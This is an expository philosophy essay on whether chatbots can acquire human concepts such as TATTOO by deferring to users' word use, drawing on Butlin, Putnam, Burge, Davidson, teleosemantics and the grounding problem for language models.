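# Whether Chatbots Can Acquire Human Concepts by Deferring to Their Users

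## The tattoo case and what it is to have a concept

A chatbot is a computer system that converses with people in ordinary language to do a job for them, such as answering questions or advising on symptoms. Whether such a system can mean anything by its words is an old question in the philosophy of mind, and the answer depends largely on whether it can have concepts. If a patient says "I have a rash", a listener who lacks the concept of a rash has not understood her, even if the listener replies fluently. Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, argued that chatbots could get the concepts they need from the people they talk to. One way they could do this is by deference, which means letting other speakers' use of a word set the standard for one's own.

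Butlin's example is a medical triage chatbot that questions a patient, works out a likely diagnosis and recommends what to do next. No such product existed when he wrote. Babylon Health, a private healthcare company in London, was claiming in 2020 that its AI could understand the way people describe their symptoms, but its symptom checker still relied on multiple-choice questions. Butlin therefore imagined a successor that has learnt that "tattoo" refers to an ink mark on the skin. A user consults it about a rash that seems to have come from a marker pen used on their body. The chatbot calls the pen mark a tattoo, and the user corrects it. The chatbot should then change how it uses the word to fit the correction. If it does, Butlin says, we have reason to hold that it has the concept TATTOO (names of concepts go in capitals), and that it has it in virtue of its deference to human users.

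Butlin's tattoo case raises the questions of whether the chatbot has the concept TATTOO and, if so, whether deference gives it that concept. Before the correction, the chatbot may have been wrong about tattoos, because it counted pen marks among them. Or it may have been thinking correctly about ink marks on skin in general, but using the wrong word for them. Its output would be the same either way. Butlin needs the chatbot to have been wrong about tattoos, and he points to its readiness to accept correction.

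### Four terms and three achievements

In this debate, a concept is a part of a thought that can recur in many others. Someone who thinks that her tattoo has faded, and later that tattoos are expensive, has used the concept of a tattoo twice.

The content of a concept is what it refers to, and two concepts have the same content if and only if they have the same reference. An English speaker thinking about skin and a German speaker thinking about *Haut* have concepts with the same content. (Some philosophers use "content" for more than reference. Butlin does not.)

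A conception is the information that a thinker associates with a concept. Butlin's example is Leibniz. A scholar's conception of Leibniz might fill a bookshelf, while a layperson's might be just "German philosopher, big wig". Both can still think about Leibniz, and the layperson can understand what the scholar says about him. Our conceptions change whenever we learn something, but the concept can stay the same.

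Cognitive significance is harder to define. It concerns how a concept presents its referent to the thinker. Two concepts have the same cognitive significance when the thinker takes it as obvious that they refer to the same thing. A traveller who takes paracetamol at home might find acetaminophen on sale in New York without realising that they are the same drug. Her two concepts have the same content but differ in cognitive significance, so she can sensibly wonder whether acetaminophen works better than paracetamol.

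These terms help distinguish three achievements that are easy to confuse: producing a word correctly, having the concept it expresses, and fully understanding that concept. A singer who has learnt an Italian aria by ear gets every word right but may not know what any of them means. A person who knows only that viruses are tiny and make you ill still has the concept of a virus, since when she worries that she has caught one, her worry is about viruses. Full understanding, of the kind a virologist has, requires much more. Philosophers say that a thinker has incomplete understanding when she has a concept but is ignorant or mistaken about what it applies to.

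Butlin's chatbot misuses the word "tattoo" and has at best a poor grasp of what tattoos are. Neither fact shows that it lacks the concept. Equally, a chatbot that never put a foot wrong with the word might be in the singer's position. (Having the right concepts is also not all there is to understanding what people say. A listener has to work out what the speaker means in the context, and Butlin sets that skill aside.)

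### Language models, post-training and chatbots

In 2021 it was natural to ask about two kinds of system separately. A language model is an artificial neural network, that is, a large web of simple units whose connections carry adjustable numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a plain account of how engineers train one. They feed it text, and an algorithm nudges the weights, over and over, so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). What the network learns is a probability for each possible next token given the tokens so far:

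P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a trained model might put its highest probability on "be". To write at length, it adds a predicted token to the text and runs again on the result. GPT-3, the model Butlin discussed, has 175 billion adjustable parameters and was trained on hundreds of billions of words.

This process produces a model that is good at continuing text but not much use for anything else. If given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training data. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Engineers first train it further on example prompts paired with suitable replies, which teach it the format and norms of conversation. Then they use people's rankings of its responses to train it towards replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. ChatGPT is the product of both stages.

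Butlin treated language models and chatbots as different things, and concluded that a chatbot could have the concepts that human words express but GPT-3 could not. A typical chatbot today is a language model that has gone through post-training, so it takes some argument to say which conclusion applies to it.

Both kinds of system Butlin considered were limited to text. He knew of systems that handle images but left them out. A triage chatbot might receive the message "I have a headache" or "I have a tingling sensation in my toes". It has no head or toes and has never touched skin, seen ink or been in pain, so it can draw only on what people write about these things.

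Millière and Buckner connect this with what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the grounding problem in 1990. Nobody could learn a language from a dictionary in that language alone, because each entry leads only to more words and never to the things they refer to. A system that learns from text seems to have the same problem. It can discover that "tattoo" tends to appear near "ink", "needle" and "regret", but that looks like knowledge about the word rather than about tattoos.

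### Putnam and Davidson on the Turing test

Long before GPT-3, two well-known philosophers drew the pessimistic conclusion while discussing the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes. It took longer, but Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test.

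Putnam (2012), in *Brains in a vat*, a chapter from 1981, argued that a machine that only converses cannot use human words meaningfully, because it has too little direct interaction with the things we talk about most. His argument relies on the idea that what a person thinks about depends partly on what she has been in contact with. Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, illustrates this idea with John and Twin-John, who are alike molecule for molecule and have matching visual experiences. Bob causes John's experience and Twin-Bob causes Twin-John's, so John can think about Bob and Twin-John cannot. By this standard, a chatbot seems to have little contact with Bob, or with ink. Putnam was also a founder of social externalism, the view about words and concepts that Butlin relies on to reach the opposite conclusion.

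Davidson (2004) gives a more detailed case in *Problems of Rationality*, a collection that contains his 1990 essay on the test. He grants that if the machine's answers are grammatical and fit the questions, this can't be an accident, and knowledge of English and of the world must lie behind them. But that knowledge may be the programmer's. A programmer who understood the words and how they connect with things may have given the machine only connections between words and other words. In that case the sentences on the screen have a meaning, but the machine means nothing by them. An interrogator who sees only text can't tell whether this is so. Davidson therefore objects that the test shows the interrogator too little outward behaviour, whereas the usual objection is that it looks only at outward behaviour.

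Davidson therefore proposes putting the machine in view, so that the interrogator can watch how its words vary with objects and events they can both observe. Even then, using a word at the right times would not show that the machine understands it. Suppose the machine has sensors and produces "That's a dog" whenever it is asked and a dog is in range. If a person did this, we would assume that she had learnt the word through experience of dogs, but a machine might have had the response built in. Davidson compares a man who has never seen or heard of dogs but has met "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. When this man sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. Davidson concludes that a computer that has never experienced a dog cannot mean *dog* by "dog", and that there is no reason to think it means anything. He writes that thought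 and meaning "require a history of a particular sort". He does not rule out thinking computers, but he holds that one would need such a history and a body that resembled ours in important ways.

The demand for a history threatens Butlin's view much more than the complaint that an interrogator can't tell from text alone what a machine means. The complaint about the interrogator concerns evidence, and the machine could still mean a great deal by its words. The demand for a history is harder to meet, because a triage chatbot's history includes many sentences people have written about tattoos and, in Butlin's story, one user's correction, but no tattoos themselves.

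Davidson doesn't quite say whether that could be enough history. He stipulates that the man with the cogs has not even heard of dogs, which would be odd to add if hearing of them could make no difference. He also says that you don't know a person whom you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with, so he seems to allow that letters can put you in touch with their writer, though perhaps not with a dog the writer describes. On the other hand, he doubts that a machine gets any knowledge of dogs just because someone who had that knowledge helped build it. Butlin's argument addresses the question that these remarks leave open.

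Kuczynski thinks that Davidson proves less than he claims. Kuczynski argues that a brain in a vat, cut off from the world, can't think about Socrates or water because it lacks the right causal connections, but it can dream and do mathematics, and nobody would put it in the same category as a rock. A machine that lacks such connections may therefore lack certain concepts and still be able to think. This seems right to me about the vat, but it helps Butlin only a little, since his chatbot needs particular concepts and those may be the ones it lacks.

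(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "His verdict on the vat is plausible, but it helps Butlin only a little, since his chatbot needs particular concepts and those may be the very ones it loses.")

Kuczynski thinks a brain in a vat could still have some concepts. On his view, having the concept LEG requires only knowing what legs do for a creature. It is hard to say whether the brain could also have TATTOO. A mark is a tattoo largely because of how someone made it. A description could convey that process, but it would mention ink and skin, which raises the same question about INK and SKIN.

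### Butlin's argument in outline

Butlin does not set out his argument in numbered steps. Put that way, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A system can understand a human language only if it shares concepts with the speakers. At the least, it needs concepts with the same content as some of their common words, such as SKIN, RED and RASH.
2. To have such a concept, a system must be able to represent the thing in question. It must also be able to recombine the elements of its representations: if it can think that this skin is red and that plant is green, it can also think that this skin is green. Philosophers call this ability systematicity.
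3. What a system represents depends on what its makers designed or trained it to do. A triage chatbot has the job of diagnosing people, so it has reason to represent their skin and their rashes. GPT-3 has the job of continuing text, so it represents only words.
4. A chatbot could have systematicity, and would do its job better with it.
5. Social externalism is true: what a word means in a community partly determines the content of the concept that a member of the community associates with it, even if that member's understanding is incomplete.
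6. Deference is one way in which this happens. A thinker defers if she is disposed to change her use of a word, and of the concept that goes with it, so as to match the use of those who know better.
7. A chatbot can have this disposition, and the one in the tattoo case does. (Butlin adds that two other accounts of how words pass on concepts would let chatbots in as well.)
8. A chatbot's lack of perceptual experience is a form of incomplete understanding. It gives the chatbot an unusual conception of tattoos or headaches, but it does not stop the chatbot from sharing our concepts in the way that understanding requires.
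9. Therefore a chatbot can have TATTOO, and many other human concepts, by deferring to the people who use the words.

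## Why a speaker who half understands a word can still have its concept

Butlin wants to say that the chatbot was wrong about tattoos rather than right about something else. To do so, he relies on social externalism, which goes back to two papers from the 1970s. The papers aren't about machines, and both start from the fact that people constantly use words they only half understand.

### Elms, gold and Twin Earth

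In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech. To him, each is just a common deciduous tree. He nevertheless means elms by "elm". If he pointed at a beech and called it an elm he would be wrong, and any forester could put him right. Nothing he knows about the two trees could account for this, because he knows the same things about both. (Putnam says that his "concept" of an elm is the same as his concept of a beech. He is talking about the information he associates with each word, which is a conception. His concepts ELM and BEECH refer to different trees.)

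Putnam's explanation is that there is a division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but few need to know the test, because they can ask someone who does. The community as a whole can therefore tell gold from its lookalikes even though most of its members can't, and the community's method determines what the word applies to when any member uses it. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, whereas philosophers had thought of words as more like hammers, which one person can use alone. He thinks some words, such as "chair", can be used without relying on experts.

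Putnam uses a thought experiment to argue that no difference in his head, even an unnoticed one, ties "elm" to elms and "beech" to beeches. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, where the words "elm" and "beech" are switched. His duplicate there has the same brain, the same sensations and the same sentences running through his mind, but means beeches when he says "elm", because that is the word for beeches in his language. Putnam concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head", since the two heads are alike and the difference in meaning must come from outside them.

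His target was a pair of assumptions that philosophers had long held together. One is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a thinker could be in that state whatever else existed. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, that is, the set of things it is true of. Put together, they give a chain:

psychological state → meaning → extension

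If each link holds, two speakers in the same psychological state cannot differ in what their words apply to. Putnam and his duplicate differ in this way, so at least one link must fail.

The best-known Twin Earth story is about water. The liquid in Twin Earth's lakes and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two apart, but Putnam holds that an English speaker of the time still meant H₂O by "water", while her duplicate meant XYZ. Since there were no experts to defer to, the difference must have been due to the liquid. Putnam himself remarks that the case doesn't involve the division of linguistic labour, or not in the same way. The case is of little use to Butlin, whose chatbot has had no contact with water. He needs the elm case, in which other people supply what the speaker lacks.

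### The man with arthritis in his thigh

Putnam wrote about what words apply to, and he was willing to say that the English speaker of 1750 and her duplicate had the same thoughts. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued that people's thoughts can also differ in such cases. Butlin needs this stronger claim because concepts are parts of thoughts. Burge's argument has three steps.

In the first step, a man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks, correctly, that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this can't be right, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

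The second step is to imagine that the same man grew up in a different community. His body, experiences and dispositions are the same, as are the words he hears and says, up to the moment he tells the doctor his fear. But in this community, doctors, dictionaries and well-informed lay people all use "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, some of them outside the joints. Philosophers often call this wider class "tharthritis". The man's use of the word, which was a mistake in our community, is correct in this one.

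The third step is to ask what he thinks there. Burge answers that the man has no thoughts about arthritis. Nobody around him uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis, he has no other word for it, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is expressing the belief that he has tharthritis there, and he may well be right. So his thoughts differ between the two communities, although his internal bodily states are the same. Burge is therefore denying the thesis, as Dierig states it in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, that two people with identical internal bodily states must have the same mental states.

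On Burge's account, the man has the concept ARTHRITIS before the doctor corrects him. Burge compares the man's thoughts before any correction takes place, and he remarks that the man could have died at the moment he first voiced his fear. If deference explains why the man has the concept, his deference must already have been in place when he walked into the surgery. The same would apply to Butlin's chatbot and the concept TATTOO.

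The community also contributes to the concepts of people who have made no mistake, since they too would have accepted correction if they had needed it. Suppose the man believes, correctly, that arthritis occurs only in joints. If he were moved, unchanged, to the community where "arthritis" means tharthritis, his understanding of the word would be incomplete. He would be surprised if a doctor there told him he had arthritis in his thigh, but he would take the doctor's word for it, so his concept there would again be THARTHRITIS.

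Burge added the case of the sofa in 1986, in *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind*. A man learns the word "sofa" in the normal way and can pick out sofas as well as anyone. Then he comes to think that sofas are works of art or religious artefacts, that most would collapse if people sat on them, and that talk of sitting on them hides their real purpose. His theory is false, but it is still about sofas. He has a duplicate in another community, where the objects that look like sofas really are religious artefacts. The duplicate holds the same theory and is right, but he is not thinking about sofas, because there are none around him.

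The sofa case involves a different kind of mistake. The man with arthritis lacked information that any dictionary could have given him, so one might blame his mistake on poor English. The man with the sofa theory knows what the dictionary says, but he thinks everybody is wrong about sofas. A thinker can therefore doubt even the statement that seems to define a word and still have the concept. The case is also a problem for a simple account of deference, because this man does not believe what the experts tell him. If he defers at all, he would have to do so in some other way.

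### Testing the premises

Burge's argument comes out as follows.

1. In our community, the man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. So he has ARTHRITIS, although he is wrong about where arthritis can occur.
2. The same man, with nothing inside him changed, could have lived in a community where "arthritis" means tharthritis.
3. If he had, the concept he associates with the word would have been THARTHRITIS.
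4. ARTHRITIS and THARTHRITIS differ in reference, and therefore in content.
5. So what is inside a thinker does not settle the content of his concepts. The meanings of words in his community help to settle it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which is supported by the way we ordinarily report beliefs. A nurse who wrote "patient thinks his arthritis has spread to his thigh" would have made an accurate note. If we refused to say this of people with partial knowledge, we could hardly report anyone's beliefs about diseases, contracts or engines. A critic may object that this is only intuition. *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year Olds*, a paper on intuition in semantics, observes that the whole externalist view rests on intuitions elicited by thought experiments. Those would be a poor basis for a theory of the brain, but premise 1 concerns whether an ordinary belief report is true,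 and the way we make such reports is at least relevant evidence about that.

Premise 2 is open to an objection, even though words could obviously have had other meanings. Perhaps people in the other community mean arthritis by "arthritis" and have a false medical theory about where it occurs. To rule this out, Burge seems to need it to be true by definition that arthritis affects only joints. But then the man at home has the definition wrong, and it becomes harder to insist that he has the concept. I think Burge can avoid this problem, because he needs the two communities to apply the word to different things and can stipulate that they do. The doctors in the other community have examined inflamed joints and sore thighs, know how they differ, and use one word for both, so nobody there has a false medical theory. This reply doesn't require any statement about arthritis to be beyond doubt,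 a requirement the sofa case would count against.

Premise 3 is hard to deny for anyone who accepts premise 1. Nothing about the man himself distinguishes inflamed joints from other aches, so if the people around him don't distinguish them either, nothing does. Premise 4 is true by definition if content is reference, as it is for Butlin. Burge usually means something richer by "content", but he explicitly says that the man's notions differ in what they apply to, so his conclusion also holds in Butlin's sense of the word.

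### Four ways of keeping thoughts inside the thinker

The philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerated when she told the New Statesman that "we're all externalists now." Individualists hold that what a person thinks depends, in the relevant sense, only on what is inside her, and they have several ways of resisting Burge's argument.

Opponents can reply that the man has a concept of his own. He has always used "arthritis" for a complaint that can affect joints and thighs alike, so his concept was THARTHRITIS all along, in both communities, and his belief about his thigh may have been true. But his reaction to the doctor counts against this. If he had meant something else by the word, the doctor's remark would not have contradicted him, and we'd expect him to say something like "All right, call it what you like, but I've got the same thing in my thigh as in my wrists." Instead he drops the diagnosis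 and asks what is wrong with his thigh. The reply also has an awkward consequence. If one false belief about arthritis were enough to give him a private concept, he and his doctor would have been talking about different things for years, even when they agreed about his wrists.

An individualist could answer that the man swaps his old concept for the doctor's when she corrects him. That would explain why he drops the word, but not why he also gives up the belief. If a patient insisted that his thigh and his wrists had the same complaint, whatever its name, I would be inclined to side with the individualist about him. So the argument works for people who treat the community's usage as the standard for their own, as most of us usually do.

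Davidson criticised Burge for letting social usage decide what a speaker means. He held that we find out what she means by working out the best interpretation of what she says and does. Jackman's *Individualism and Interpretation* argues that the two views are compatible, because one can explain meaning from facts about individual speakers without holding that each speaker's meaning is independent of everyone else's. This seems a sensible way to take the arthritis case. The doctor's usage bears on what the man thinks because of how the man himself treats her corrections.

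A second reply is that his mistake is only about a word, because he wrongly believes that "arthritis" applies to the trouble in his thigh. He does have that false belief, but he can also have a false belief about his thigh, and that second belief is what brought him to the surgery. Individualists must therefore still explain what he believes about his thigh. If they say he believes he has arthritis in it, they have accepted premise 1. If they say he believes he has tharthritis in it, they are again attributing the private concept to him.

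The philosopher Brian Loar has a better reply, which accepts Burge's conclusion but denies that it matters for psychology. He holds that differences in how we report beliefs need not match differences in the beliefs themselves. In one example, Paul has a French nanny who always calls cats "chats", and he comes to believe that all chats have tails. He also learns the word "cat" elsewhere, without realising that cats are chats, and comes to believe that all cats have tails. We would report both as the belief that all cats have tails. Yet Paul has two beliefs, and they lead to different actions. If somebody tells him that a cat has got into the garden, he won't go looking for a chat. Conversely, we would report the beliefs of the man with arthritis differently in the two communities, but he behaves the same way in both, so whatever explains his behaviour is presumably the same. Loar calls this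 psychological content, and it depends only on what is inside the thinker.

Seymour (1992), in *Les experiences de Burge et les contenus de pensee*, agrees with Loar that Burge's 1979 argument affects only how we attribute attitudes, not the contents that cognitive psychology deals with. McKinsey also examines the argument's two situations and denies that they show that belief contents depend on the community.

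Burge had already attacked a simple version of this idea. In *Other Bodies* (1982), he considers Alfred, who looks at an apple and thinks that it is wholesome. If someone had put an identical-looking rotten apple in its place, his belief would have been false. Burge agrees that Alfred's state of mind would be the same, since he'd be applying the same content to a different apple. But he denies that thinkers on Earth and Twin Earth likewise share a content for "water" and merely apply it to different liquids. In English, "water" doesn't change its reference with the occasion, as "this" and "here" do. An Earth speaker who visited Twin Earth and called the stuff in the lakes "water" would be wrong. And when we report that someone hopes there is water nearby, we can't freely replace "water" with "the liquid that flowed from the rock when Moses struck it", even if that is the same liquid. We use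 the word to report how the person thinks of the liquid as well as which liquid it is, so the difference between the Earth and Twin Earth thinkers is a difference in what they think.

This deals with the comparison to "this" and "here", but I don't think it deals with Loar. He could agree about "water" and still hold that explaining what people do requires some further content that duplicates share. Burge later replied that psychology doesn't work that way. Egan reports in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* that Burge takes his thought experiments to undermine individualism in psychology itself. One of Burge's examples was David Marr's theory of vision, which describes states of the visual system by the edges and surfaces in the world that normally cause them.

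Butlin can leave that dispute open because he needs only for the concepts to refer to the same thing, and Loar accepts that the beliefs we attribute to people depend on their community. Paul's CAT and CHAT refer to the same animals but differ in cognitive significance, as PARACETAMOL and ACETAMINOPHEN do for the traveller in New York. Two thinkers' concepts might also differ in this way. That could hinder understanding, but it would be no reason to deny that the concepts have the same content.

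Noam Chomsky has a more basic objection, because he doubts that there are public meanings for anyone's concepts to depend on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a language is realised in an individual's brain, and that treating languages as things people share does not help build an empirical theory. In a passage quoted in *Mind Language and the Limits of Inquiry*, he describes the object of study as the brain, with its states and functions, and hopes that the study of mind and language will one day join up with biology.

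Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, turn this approach on the claim that a language model's words refer because they have the right history of human use. They complain that nobody has said precisely what a speech community is. In their view, people understand one another because their individual languages overlap enough, and words don't refer to anything: people do, by using them. They do allow that "externalist logic" applies to a narrow class of expressions such as proper names and words for natural kinds. But they ask what history could tie "democracy" or "love" to a thing in the world. (Their concession sits oddly with their later claim that neither language models nor their words can refer.)

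An externalist can grant Chomsky much of this. Botanists have no use for the category of weeds, but weeds exist, and a gardener can be wrong about whether she has pulled one up. Similarly, the science of the language faculty may have no use for what "arthritis" means in a community, but Burge's patient is still wrong about arthritis. Burge's argument needs only a patient, a doctor and the patient's readiness to defer to the doctor's use of a word, so he doesn't have to say where English begins and ends. A Polish botanist could correct you about whether the tree in your garden was an elm even if the Latin name were the only word you shared.

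The charge of narrowness is fair against a theory that relies on the hidden nature of water, or on a chain of uses leading back to a person's naming, as Saul Kripke proposed for names. It is weaker against Burge, because his sofa case doesn't depend on what sofas are made of or on a chain leading back to a first sofa. The man with the theory takes part in a shared practice of making, using and talking about sofas. This helps Butlin, because tattoos are much more like sofas than like water. A mark is a tattoo mostly because of how people made it, and people can be wrong about that and accept correction.

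### How much the premise gives Butlin

If social externalism is true, a thinker's ignorance or error about something does not by itself show that she lacks the concept of it, and the same goes for the chatbot's mistake about the pen mark. But a thinker can be too wrong to have the concept. Burge remarks that if a man took "orangutan" to be the name of a fruit drink, we would not say that he believes he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast.

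Burge's and Putnam's examples don't show that the chatbot has the concept TATTOO, or any concept at all. Burge describes his patient as rational, intelligent and generally competent in English, and gives him many true beliefs about arthritis before adding the false one. Putnam can confuse elms with beeches and still think about trees. The community's usage helps to settle which concept such speakers have, but nobody doubts that they have some concept. A parrot that picks up the word "elm" from a forester doesn't acquire the concept ELM just because it lives with an expert on elms. Putnam and Burge could assume that their speakers were thinkers, but Butlin has to argue that a chatbot is one.

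## What a chatbot must have before deference can work

Before he turns to deference, Butlin argues that a chatbot could have concepts. It would need internal states that are about things outside language, such as skin and ink. It would also need systematicity, the ability to recombine the parts of those states into new thoughts. Readiness to change a word when a user asks isn't enough. A word processor's find-and-replace command will change "tattoo" to "pen mark" throughout a document, but that doesn't give the program the concept TATTOO.

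### From a system's task to what its states represent

Butlin takes his account of representation from a tradition that includes the philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea. Much of their work tries to explain how a state can misrepresent something. Suppose a state of a frog's brain represented whatever caused it. Flies usually cause it, but bees sometimes do. The state would then represent flies-or-bees, and the frog would make no mistake when it snapped at a bee. Millière and Buckner use this case to explain why a causal link alone can't give a state its content.

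The usual solution is to ask what the state is for. Frogs have it because it helped earlier frogs catch flies, so its function is to carry information about flies. If a bee triggers the state, the state fails to perform that function, and the frog has mistaken the bee for a fly.

Butlin holds that a descriptive representation is, roughly, anything with the function of conveying or storing information about how things are. For example, the sentence "My skin is red" has the function of conveying the information that the speaker's skin is red. In Butlin's sense of "information", a speaker can convey this only if their skin is red, so the sentence is true if it is red and false if it isn't.

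He then moves from whole systems to their parts. What a system is supposed to do determines which of its behaviour counts as success. A part of the system gets the function of carrying information about something because that information helps the system to succeed. So if we know a system's task, we can make a reasonable guess at what its states represent:

task → information the task requires → probable content of the system's states

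Butlin admits that such inferences are uncertain, because there is often more than one way to do a job. For example, a lift could stop at the right floor by using a sensor on each floor or by counting the turns of its motor.

A triage chatbot has to find out what is probably wrong with a patient and tell her what to do about it. Butlin thinks that by far the most likely way for it to do this is to build a representation of her symptoms and history during the conversation, and combine it with stored medical knowledge to choose the next question. The representation might include the proposition that there is a red patch of skin on her calf, or that she lives in the tropics. All this information arrives as text, but whether the advice is good depends on the actual condition of her calf. If the chatbot represents the patch as on her scalp and recommends a medicated shampoo, the false representation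 explains the bad advice.

GPT-3's task was to continue a text in a probable way. To do this, it needs to represent which words it has received and in what order, a great deal about which words tend to follow which, and perhaps some grammar. Butlin concludes that it can represent the word "skin" but not skin itself. His criticism is that nothing in GPT-3 refers to skin, whereas Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argued in 2020 that language models hold the wrong sort of information about such words, because it doesn't equip them to describe their surroundings or to choose words in pursuit of a goal.

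Even if a chatbot's task settles what its states represent, deference can still have a role. A triage chatbot, for example, has to exchange information with patients in their own words. A patient who says she has a new tattoo is reporting that someone has put ink under her skin with a needle, which carries a risk of infection that drawing on skin with a marker pen doesn't. If the chatbot counted pen drawings as tattoos too, it would sometimes ask the wrong questions, so it can't do its job well unless it uses the word as she does. A natural way to fit the two halves of Butlin's view together, though he doesn't spell it out, is that the task explains why the chatbot represents marks on skin, while patients' usage determines which of those marks fall under its concept TATTOO.

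### The quiz score and two kinds of function

GPT-3 was surprisingly good at general knowledge. It answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly in the zero-shot condition of the TriviaQA test, where it gets each question without any useful context. A critic of Butlin could say that GPT-3 must therefore know things about the world, or that it has a non-linguistic function after all, because people can use it to answer questions about the world.

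Butlin answers the claim about knowledge with an example. Suppose someone asks GPT-3 who was King of England immediately before John, and it correctly answers Richard I. It may represent that John succeeded Richard. But it may only represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, which would be enough to get the answer right, since widely repeated sentences are often true. One reason Butlin gives for preferring the second explanation is that we can expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions.

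That reason is weak, because people who repeat common misconceptions are still thinking about the world. Someone who has often heard that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon has a false belief about the wall, not a true belief about a popular sentence. Butlin's explanation remains possible, but the errors aren't evidence for it unless GPT-3 makes them in a way that a misinformed person would not.

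He answers the claim about use by distinguishing two kinds of function. An artefact's proper function is what its maker intended it to do, provided that intention guided how she made or modified it and so explains its features. An expedient function is a use that did not shape the artefact. A paperback can steady a wobbly table, for example, but nobody chose its thickness for that purpose. GPT-3's makers trained it only on linguistic tasks, so any non-linguistic function it gained from quizzes could only be expedient.

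Butlin holds that only proper functions fix content. We attribute contents to a system's states to explain its behaviour, and on his view such an explanation refers back to a selection process that gave some part of the system its dispositions. A researcher who studies the insides of language models may find this too historical. If she wants to know how a model answers quiz questions, she may care only about what its parts now contribute to the answers, not why training left them as they are. On her view, GPT-3 might represent kings after all. But content would then change whenever the model's use changed. If a quiz company and a poet each ran a copy of GPT-3, identical states in the two copies could represent different things, and it would be hard to say what either copy represented while nobody was using it.

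### Whether predicting words takes more than words

Even if GPT-3's only proper function is to continue text, its states may represent more than text. Suppose a newspaper pays someone to guess the next day's headlines during an election. She succeeds if she gets the words right, and following the election helps her do that. Although her task is purely linguistic, most of the information that helps her is about politicians.

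Engineers first train language models to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from this that the models only predict tokens, and so can't do anything as sophisticated as reasoning. They argue that this inference overlooks the models' further training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Butlin's argument is more careful because he asks what information the task requires, but his answer for GPT-3 assumes that statistics about words would be enough.

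Millière and Buckner describe experiments with the board game Othello that provide some evidence against that assumption. Researchers trained a network of the same general type as GPT-3 only on transcripts of games, which list the moves but not the resulting positions. Other researchers found that they could read the board position from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a board with one square changed, the network's next prediction changed to suit the altered board. So the network had a state that carried information about the board, and it used that state to predict moves.

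Researchers could run the same kind of test on a medical chatbot. They would train a simple classifier to tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether the patient has a rash, then change that activity and see whether the advice changed accordingly. As Millière and Buckner point out, success in both steps would still not show that the internal state could misrepresent whether the patient has a rash. For that, the state must also have the function of carrying this information, which depends on how the state came about.

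Othello is a small world with fixed rules, and even there the network may have had no unified picture of the board. Later work suggests that it relied on many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. Skin diseases are much messier. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would plausibly still learn to predict the text well. This shows that a model can predict text without representing anything beyond it, but not that a model does so when the text comes from people who were describing rashes. Still, we can't simply assume that such a model represents the rashes, so Butlin's case for GPT-3 as a mere predictor of words remains respectable.

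### Post-training and new proper functions

Medical advice systems in 2026 don't fit neatly on either side of Butlin's contrast. A person with a rash can describe it in her own words to a general-purpose chatbot or to a health service built on one. Both usually use a post-trained language model, sometimes with extra training on medical questions and the ability to search medical sources. Such a system was first trained as GPT-3 was, but it now does a triage chatbot's job. The important question for Butlin is whether that job is a proper function or only an expedient one.

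His definition of proper function allows for post-training because it covers modification as well as production. If someone grinds a dinner knife into a screwdriver, turning screws becomes its proper function, even though a cutler made it to cut meat. When engineers adjust a model's weights so that it gives accurate medical advice, they seem to do something similar. A company that only puts a medical logo on an unmodified model has found a use for the model but hasn't given it a new proper function.

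Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) develop an argument of this kind in detail in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They update Harnad's grounding problem for systems that work with vectors, or long lists of numbers, instead of symbols. They ask whether a language model's internal states can be about the world in their own right or only have whatever meaning people read into them. They distinguish five things that researchers have called "grounding". Words or internal states may be connected to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a body of knowledge, or to what other speakers mean, or they may refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the last of these referential grounding and regard it as the only kind that solves the problem. Even Cojocariu (2026), who thinks the problem remains unsolved, agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that it is about reference.

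Deference looks like a way of connecting one's states to what other speakers mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such a connection isn't enough by itself, because it only ties some representations to others and leaves open how any of them refer to things in the world. A defender of deference can reply that the other speakers, here the patients, already use words that refer to tattoos. That is true, but the chatbot must still have states that can take on this reference, and Butlin's functional account is supposed to explain how it could have them.

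The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) states two conditions for referential grounding. A system's states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to things in the world, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying that information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can satisfy the causal condition in the same way, because people who deal with the world wrote the text the models are trained on. They acknowledge that a text-only model differs from a person in that *all* of its links to the world go through people.

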